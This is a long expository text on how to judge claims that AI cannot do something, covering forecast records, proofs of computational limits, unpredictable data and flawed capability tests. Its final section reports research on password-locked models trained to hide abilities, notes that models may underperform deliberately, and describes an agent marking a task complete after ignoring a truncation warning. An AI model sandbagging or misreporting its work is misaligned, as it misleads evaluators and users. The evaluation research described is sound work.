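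The list has a more basic shortcoming for judging negative predictions. The analysis left out claims that AI was impossible, because they gave no date. Fifteen of the dated predictions had failed by 2012, all because they were too optimistic. None could yet have proved too pessimistic, since nobody had built the kind of AI they predicted.

People who publish predictions may also differ from their colleagues. In the early 1970s, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach human level, and most expected it to take more than forty years. His survey covers far more people than the published forecasts of the period, but it counts as only one entry under Armstrong and Sotala's method, which uses the median expert's answer.

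In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions closely. They found that Dreyfus's 1965 paper was remarkably prescient about the difficulty of ambiguous language and the coming disappointments, but thought he went wrong by pushing his conclusions to extremes. They added that he was an outsider with no background in computing, so researchers in 1965 had reasonable grounds for ignoring him. When Armstrong announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that they had picked Dreyfus because he was partly right. This is the selection problem in reverse, since a study of outsiders who did surprisingly well leaves out those who did badly.

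The same paper shows that a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who scores the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements from the list and rated 42 percent true or mostly true. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct.

### Asking researchers for dates

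Surveys avoid much of this selection because the researchers choose the people and the questions before anyone knows the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The dates below are those by which respondents thought AI had a 50 percent chance of success.

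| Task | Date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not achieved by early 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | Achieved by early 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 a model by DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems. The best student had scored 90 |
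| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | about 2060 | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems |

The theorem task is slightly harder than it appears in the table, because the machine must also come up with the theorems. Even so, the researchers expected robots to fold laundry almost thirty years before AI matched the best mathematics students, but AI succeeded at the mathematics first. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines.

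Levermore (2023) checked all 32 forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be possible by then, and judged that AI had done ten. Progress had been faster than expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. He calculated a *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times as near.

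Levermore calls the researchers' score of 0.21 fairly good, but it mostly reflects that they got the total about right. Someone who gave every task the same 31 percent chance (ten out of 32) would have scored the same. This comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because nobody knew the total in advance and Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which counted against them.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and got 45 years. They asked others the same about every occupation and got 122 years, although a machine that can do every task can do every job. In an example from Levermore, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song typically said in ten years, but those asked for the chance in ten years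 typically said 27.5 percent. A headline that "experts do not expect AI to replace workers this century" could therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as the experts' views.

In later surveys, researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind in 27 years, or around 2050. In December 2024, the median estimate from over a thousand researchers was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

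### Radiologists, driverless cars and a warning that came true

Optimists have made worse predictions about work that involves hospitals or traffic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would obviously do better within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, in late 2026, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, about 55 percent more than when Hinton spoke.

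Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was partly right about images. Programs now match specialists at spotting particular abnormalities, and hospitals use many of them, but each program usually looks for a few findings in one type of scan. Hinton's advice about training assumed that radiologists only read images, but they also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures.

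Predictions about driverless cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven on public roads. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of cars without steering wheels by 2021, but its driverless venture closed in 2022. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020.

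Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 its cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, but people still drove nearly all the world's cars. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down a complete set of rules for driving, and Waymo's cars rely heavily on learning from examples instead. Anyone who predicted in 2016 that driverless taxis would stay rare for at least five years was also right, but such predictions are rarely quoted.

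Drew McDermott's 1984 warning of a coming collapse in AI is a rare case of a correct sceptical forecast that people remember. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade it was coming true just as McDermott had described. However, McDermott had presented the collapse as a worst case, more as a risk he wanted colleagues to take seriously than as a prediction. His warning would have been useful to investors, but it concerned money and reputations, not what machines could eventually do. Speech recognition kept improving through the slump.

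### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The most recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI. Todd, a writer who follows progress towards human-level AI, compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

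| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd again) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
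| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also misread how scores grow. When a score has just gone from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster may expect 6 and then 8. If the score is doubling, the next values are 8 and 16.

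The Forecasting Research Institute has found similar errors. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In the institute's later panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but only 10 percent by 2027. Todd's estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027.

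One such surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these misses are not independent, because better reasoning in language models raised the scores in both mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too. Todd also scored his own forecasts, and 18 months is a short time.

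Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by this date, and there was none. Overall, events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario published in 2025. Yet even that scenario projected only $38 billion in annual revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

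In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he reported that AI programs held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting contest. He still thinks his verdict was probably true when he published it, but his suspicion that language models might be the wrong tool for the job proved wrong.

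### Why there is no base rate

Nobody has followed up a large set of negative predictions about AI to find out how often they were wrong. That would require collecting the predictions before their outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones, and recording what each claimed about the task, the method and the date. Surveys come closest, but their questions are about when AI will do something, and few respondents say that it can't.

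Even a complete collection of negative predictions would not give one useful error rate, because the rate depends on the period. For the ten years after 1957, the sceptics would be right about all of Simon's predictions. For the 18 months before October 2026, they would be wrong on nearly every measure of mathematics and programming. The rate also depends on how the claims are counted. "AI can't do mathematics" could be one wrong claim, or fifty if each type of problem counts separately.

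The records help in judging particular kinds of claim. When competent people report that current systems fail at a task, they are usually right about those systems, but such reports can go out of date quickly, as de Neufville's did within a year. A forecast that some ability is decades away deserves little trust if the task is done entirely on a computer and a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Experts have recently been too cautious about such tasks by twenty years or more. Doubts about how soon machines will take over physical work or whole jobs have a better record. Driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists, for example, have taken longer than promised.

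Past forecasts offer almost no guidance on how far to trust an unqualified claim that AI will never do something. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who says "never" can go a whole career without finding out.

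## How can a real limit be told from an immature method?

Past forecasts are almost no help in judging a claim that machines will never do something, so a reader has to judge the argument behind it. Six questions help with this, and a sceptical reader could have asked all of them about the old negative verdicts when they first appeared.

### Six questions for a negative verdict

One test is whether there is a proof of the limit whose assumptions describe the system in question. Only a proof can rule out methods that nobody has invented yet, but it covers a precisely defined machine, which may differ from the one people care about. For example, Minsky and Papert's theorems about the perceptron don't apply to a network with a second adjustable layer.

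*Does the argument concern the task or only one method?* Papert complained that Dreyfus took problems that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and declared them "absolute obstacles for all possible programs". One check is whether the argument would still apply to a machine that worked in some completely unknown way. Bar-Hillel's point that a translator must know the sizes of boxes and pens would still apply, but his point that people know too many facts to list would not, because a machine might acquire facts without anyone listing them.

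Many critics name something that machines lack, so it helps to ask whether anyone can supply it. Bar-Hillel granted that one could "envisage" a machine making the same inferences as a reader, and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how to build it. His objection describes an unsolved research problem, which researchers may later solve.

*Does performance still rise with computing, data or time?* A method that keeps improving has not yet reached its limit. People can notice improvement only if they measure degrees of success. Papert thought that asking "can computers play chess, yes or no?" came close to begging the question, and he wanted to know how well particular computers played.

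Ten failures of similar programs provide little more evidence than one, so it helps to check whether systems built on different principles fail in the same way. If hand-written rules, statistics and neural networks all fail at the same point, the cause probably lies in the task or the data.

The last question is *whether people would fail under the same conditions*. If people succeed with the same information, then the information is sufficient, and at least one physical system, the brain, can use it. If people fail too, the conditions may be the cause. The test should compare results because, as Papert warned, our impression of how our minds work doesn't tell us how a machine would have to work.

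### The old verdicts, judged by what people knew then

The table leaves out everything that happened after each verdict.

| | Bar-Hillel on translation, 1960 | Dreyfus on chess, 1965 | Pierce on speech, 1969 | *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Lighthill on AI, 1972 | Critics of expert systems, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that fits the system? | No | No | No | Yes, for one adjustable layer | Only for trying every combination | No |
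| Task or method? | Some of each | Method | Some of each | Method | Method | Method |
| Could anyone supply what was missing? | Nobody knew how | Nobody knew how | Partly, by restricting the topic | Nobody knew how to train more layers | Yes, in narrow subjects | Perhaps, by learning from cases |
| Still improving? | Nobody measured it | Too few games to tell | Yes, but without common tests | No, larger pictures need larger units | Slowly | Yes, but upkeep grew too |
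| Did other designs fail too? | Hardly any tried | Hardly any tried | Hardly any tried | No, ordinary programs succeeded | Some learning programs did better | Too early to tell |
| Would people fail? | No | No | Yes, without context | At a glance, yes; with a pencil, no | Yes, if they tried every combination | No |
| Strongest claim the evidence supported | Not yet, and nobody knows how | Not yet | Not yet, and not from sound alone | Not by this machine | Not by general search alone | Not by hand-written rules alone |

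This claim is weaker in every column than the one that became famous. Bar-Hillel's case had another weakness, since he admitted that he had "no idea" how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none.

The cases where these questions would have misled people are a better test of them than the six cases, because it is easy to fit questions to cases when you know how they turned out.

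Someone who asked in 1969 whether anyone could train a network with several layers would have learned that capable researchers had tried for years and failed. It was sensible to conclude that no training method was available, yet Werbos described one five years later. In 2010, Robert Fortner correctly wrote that accuracy on conversational speech had been flat for years and that more data no longer helped. The question about different principles would have given readers reason to doubt that this was a lasting limit, since nearly all speech recognisers shared one design, but most would still have concluded that progress was over.

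The questions can also make people too hopeful. In 1985 no proof ruled out Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its founders had identified what was missing, and they had people ready to type it in. Someone answering the questions honestly would have concluded that common sense was an immature capability that this method could supply. After two thousand person-years of work, the program still hadn't begun to learn by itself.

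In 1960, it would have been correct to predict that machine translation would eventually work, but an investor who relied on that prediction would have waited half a century for it to come true.

### What the halting problem leaves open

The clearest real limit in computing is the *halting problem*, Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. He proved that no program, whatever its design, can answer it correctly in every case, and his proof needs no unproved assumption. Papert accepted limits of this sort, such as a computer's inability to decide, for every statement in standard formal logic, whether it is provable, and he added that people can't do this either. He thought that knowing of more significant limits "somewhere" would not matter to research unless someone could state where they were.

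A program that checks whether other programs will stop can be right every time it gives an answer if it is allowed to reply "don't know". Microsoft has used a checker of this kind on the software that connects Windows to printers and other devices. A checker can also run the other program and report when it stops, but if that program never stops, the checker never gives an answer.

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A program with *b* bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will then repeat itself forever. For a program with 10 bits, watching 1,024 steps is enough to tell whether it will ever halt. With 300 bits, the number of steps is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. The practical obstacle on real computers is therefore combinatorial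 explosion.

The theorem also doesn't put any particular hard case out of reach. A programmer can write a program that looks for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and stops only if it finds one. For more than 160 years, nobody knew whether such a program would stop. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI helped to establish that the program will run forever.

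### What a language model can compute in one pass

Nearly all language models use a design called the *transformer*, which processes text in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each layer processes all the words at the same time and can use information from earlier words to process later ones. One run through the layers, called a *pass*, produces one new word or piece of a word.

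In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on transformers whose internal numbers have precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In a single pass, such a transformer can do no more than a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units. The units are much like those Minsky and Papert studied, but the network has more layers.

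Such a network cannot correctly solve every system of linear equations, or every planning problem, however well it is trained. Thousands of processors can work on all the words at once, which makes transformers quick to train but also causes this weakness. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to split among processors will have similar limits.

They also give three reservations. The result is about long inputs, so a transformer may handle short ones perfectly. The exclusions depend on conjectures that nobody had proved in 2022, such as the conjecture that these shallow networks can't solve some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. And the proof doesn't apply if the model can read its own earlier output, as a chatbot does when it writes.

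Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out what that last condition is worth. Every word a model writes for itself before answering gives it another pass, and it can use the text as a notebook. The gain depends on how many such steps it takes:

| Steps for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute, under standard conjectures |
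|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a shallow threshold network can |
| log *n* | About 10 | Slightly more at best |
| *n* | 1,000 | Any process that moves among a fixed number of states as it reads |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a network of one-way streets is reachable from another |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Depends on the power | Every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps, and no others |

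With enough steps, the special weakness of transformers disappears, leaving only the limits that apply to all computers. The proofs of what transformers can do use a slightly modified design, and they show that suitable connection strengths exist but not that training will find them. Minsky and Papert had made the same distinction about perceptrons. The steps also cost money, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that running a large model for a very long chain of steps is practical.

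A shuffling puzzle illustrates the difference. Five numbered cups stand in the order 1 2 3 4 5. Moving the first cup behind the third gives 2 3 1 4 5, and then moving the cup now in third place to the end gives 2 3 4 5 1. Anyone who writes down the order after every move can follow a thousand moves. Moves of this kind can produce 60 different orders, so a guess is right one time in 60.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this puzzle, with sequences of 8 to 128 moves. The transformers that wrote down each step solved sequences of every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased those steps before the answer. Those trained to answer at once solved short sequences and failed on long ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

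He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger, publicly available models on mathematics problems, which cut accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for a limit, because nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on those problems. Accuracy may also have dropped partly because the erased text often contained the answer.

The claim that "a transformer cannot track a long series of changes" is true of a single pass, but not of a model that is allowed to write out its steps. A user who tells the model to reply with a single word can bring the limit back by preventing it from writing out those steps.

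### Limits that rest on conjectures

In October 2026 computer scientists lost an assumption behind many of their limits, the *exponential time hypothesis* of 1999. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some formulas with *n* variables, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the work. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower limits on the steps needed for many other tasks, such as finding a group of people in a network who all know each other.

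OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, gives the running time of the new method as roughly 2 to the power of

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*),

times a constant in the exponent. This eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for any *c*, however small. The results that began "if the hypothesis is true" are still correct as logic, but they no longer set a limit on anything.

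The practical effect is much smaller. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be about 1.05*n* for a formula with a thousand variables, making the method slower than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. At a million variables, the exponent would be 0.97*n*. The method also leaves open whether all such problems have fast solutions, the question known as P versus NP. Aaronson's confidence that some don't fell from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation, then rose to 96 a month later when a related conjecture about algebra was proved.

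Experts had made the opposite mistake about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by the 2020s others had brought it down to 2.37. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident the lowest possible exponent was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, which no one could have told from fifty years of steady improvement. For *n* = 10,000, that means roughly a billion steps instead of the hundred million the optimists had hoped for, and no future method can close the gap.

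### When the answer is not in the data

More computing doesn't help if the data don't contain the answer. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which used a survey that followed American children from birth to age 15. Hundreds of researchers used family data collected up to age nine to try to predict six outcomes at 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

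The design guarded against programs that merely memorise. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) describes how the organisers gave out full data for half of the 4,242 families, used an eighth to give competitors feedback, and kept the outcomes of the remaining 1,591 secret until the end. Competitors submitted 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all of them predicted poorly.

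The organisers scored the models with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average scores 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best scores were around 0.2, and only for some of the outcomes. If predicting the average grade for every child is typically off by 0.70 points, a model that scores 0.2 is typically off by 0.70 × √0.8, or about 0.63. The organisers found that the winning models barely beat a simple one that used four facts about each family.

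Better methods might not help, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Imagine two children whose records at age nine are the same, but whose average grades at 15 are 2.0 and 3.0. Any program must make the same prediction for both. The best choice is 2.5, which is wrong by half a point for each child. The spread of outcomes among people with the same record sets a minimum error that only new information can lower.

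It is harder to establish how much of the failure this explains. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. A parent may lose a job when the child is twelve, and no survey at age nine can record that. But many survey answers were also missing, and about 2,100 families are few for a program that must choose among thousands of recorded facts, though more families would help with the small sample.

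To find out what the survey had missed, researchers selected 45 families from three cities for long interviews, deliberately including the children whose grades the best model had predicted least accurately. They concluded that people should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with complicated methods and large data sets. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extends the finding far beyond the original six outcomes. It also notes that earlier studies typically found low predictability, although results were better for some outcomes and data sets.

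Because so many different methods failed alike, the fault is unlikely to lie in any one of them. Their failure is evidence of a limit on what can be predicted from this survey, but it doesn't show that no machine could do better with other data. The Challenge also didn't test whether a teacher who knew the children would have predicted better.

An easy target can hide the same sort of limit. Programs seemed to predict scientists' careers well when the target was the *h-index*, the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The h-index cannot fall, so a forecast close to its present value is bound to look good. *Predictability of Complex Systems* attributes most of the programs' apparent success to this property of the index, and little to any ability to predict a scientist's future work.

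### Can a list of questions anticipate a new method?

No one can tell a real limit from an immature method. Nobody in 1960 could have asked whether a network trained on most of the world's public text would learn the sizes of playpens. A reader who answers all six questions honestly may still be proved wrong a year later, as Fortner's readers were.

The questions can show how strong a claim the evidence supports. The failure of one design supports "not by this method". "Not soon" requires more evidence, such as several different designs failing in the same way while performance stays flat and nobody knows how to supply the missing part. "Never" requires proof of a limit that covers every possible system, and the proof can't rely on an unproved conjecture. Bar-Hillel, for example, published a claim of "never" when he had decent evidence only for "not soon".

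None of this predicts how long a missing ingredient will take to arrive. The one missing from translation in 1960 took more than fifty years, while the one missing from speech recognition in 2010 took about one. In both cases, experts asked what was missing would have given much the same answer, that computers would first need something like human understanding and that nobody knew how to provide it.

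## How can a test miss an ability that a system already has?

Most claims that AI lacks an ability start from a failed test, and a failure is usually weaker evidence than a success. A program that keeps beating strong players can play chess, but one that loses may be a weak player, or it may have run out of time or received the moves in a notation it couldn't read.

### Competence and performance

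Psychologists have the same difficulty when they test infants and animals. They distinguish between *competence*, what someone knows, and *performance*, what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to linguistics in 1965. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught squeaked" breaks no rule of English, but most people get lost in it because they can't keep track of all its parts.

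Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines mostly neglect the distinction between performance and competence. Babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they expect things to fall. They may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language than their inability to speak English.

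One way to make a comparison fairer is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put an artificial retina in front of such networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly. Another way is to give people the machine's limits. Some networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a pattern of noise a "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. A third way is to adapt the task to each side, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

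Even with these precautions, nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. People and networks saw the same simple pictures and chose between the same two answers, so Firestone concluded that the difference was real. He limited this conclusion to networks of that design and mentioned that other researchers had found an inefficient way around the problem.

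### How much a failure proves

Suppose that before a test the probability that a system has some ability is *p*. A capable system passes with probability *q*, and an incapable one never passes. After one failure, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*).

This example starts with a 50 percent probability that a system has an ability and assumes that a system without it always fails the test. If a capable system would pass only 30 percent of the time, one failure lowers that probability to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 percent. If a capable system would pass 95 percent of the time, one failure lowers it to 0.025/0.525, or about 5 percent. In both cases, a single success would raise it to 100 percent.

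Further failures add evidence only if they are independent. A pass rate of 30 percent could mean that every attempt has its own 30 percent chance, or that 30 percent of test set-ups always work and the rest never do. A tester who sticks to one set-up would then have to draw very different conclusions:

| Failures in one set-up | Probability of the ability if each attempt has its own 30% chance | Probability of the ability if the set-up either always works or never does |
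|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 26% | 41% |
| 10 | 3% | 41% |

For example, if the software cuts off the end of the instructions, the tenth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Ten failures in ten independently chosen set-ups would lower the probability to 3 percent in either case.

A test with few attempts can also miss rare successes. A system that succeeds once in 50 independent tries will fail a single try 98 percent of the time, but it has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Whether such an ability is useful depends on whether anyone can recognise the success. A burglar can use a method that opens one lock in fifty because he can see when a lock opens, but a diagnosis that is right one time in fifty doesn't help a doctor who can't tell when it is right.

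### Asking in a different way

In their experiment with the words "Let's think step by step", Kojima and colleagues also tried showing the model eight solved arithmetic problems first. The model scored 33.8 percent when the examples gave just the answers and 93 percent when they included the reasoning.

Another of their tests shows how a bad set-up can exaggerate the effect of elicitation. The model had to decide whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.8 to 91.4 percent. But guessing should give a score of about 50 percent, so the low score suggested a fault in the test. With a different phrase asking for the final answer, the model scored 53.8 percent without reasoning and 87.8 percent with it. The gain was still large, but less than half the original one.

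Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to match the gain from such improvements. For example, one small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing, so the gain was equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original.

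The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions but none on many other language tests. Some techniques also made the model need a hundred times as much computing power to run.

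A model with a calculator also raises the question of whether the ability belongs to the model or to the calculator. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model has an ability if some *reasonable* prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell a model to translate French words like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. They noted that this definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a better prompt.

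### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Researchers usually don't know the most a model can do, so they can't measure how much a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore the good answers by further training without the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models got when given the password.

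For programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance in others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The method had two weaknesses. Training on a mediocre model's solutions restored only part of the ability, however many solutions the researchers used. Training without solutions, by rewarding correct answers, worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it produced almost no correct answers to reward. These weaknesses matter most for abilities that exceed those of the people who would write the examples. The experiment probably also overstates how easy recovery usually is, because a password is a simple switch,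 and abilities that go unnoticed in ordinary models may be harder to reach. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability.

### Larger budgets

A test can miss an ability if it cuts off a model's answer too early. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a check that asked 11 models to answer the same prompt in a fixed format. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, eight gave invalid output, all because they reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 8,000, all 11 gave valid output. Critics said a 2025 Apple study that tested models on puzzles had a similar problem.

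Limits matter most for *agents*, language models that work on a task on their own with tools such as a command line. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual, let them submit new answers, and had them summarise their earlier work when it became too long to process at once.

| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
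|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

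The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in programming were small partly because the limits were already high. The medical scores hardly changed even with 600 times as many tokens, so a low score there is better evidence of a missing ability, at least when the models are run this way.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, has found larger effects in tests of hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time, from roughly two hours of human work to 14 hours. An agent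 uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes the models look unable to handle long tasks.

It used to be reasonable to test models with small token limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), extra tokens rarely changed the results until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. But success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so repeating the gain from raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require a limit of a billion.

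More tokens don't help every model. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a larger allowance for reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points. In a joint testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger allowance on a set of hacking problems.

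Some failures are unrelated to the limit being tested. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an agent that had to process a file with millions of entries. Its file-reading tool showed only the beginning, with a warning that the rest had been cut. The agent ignored the warning, answered the 49 entries it could see, and marked the task complete with about 99 percent of its five million tokens unused.

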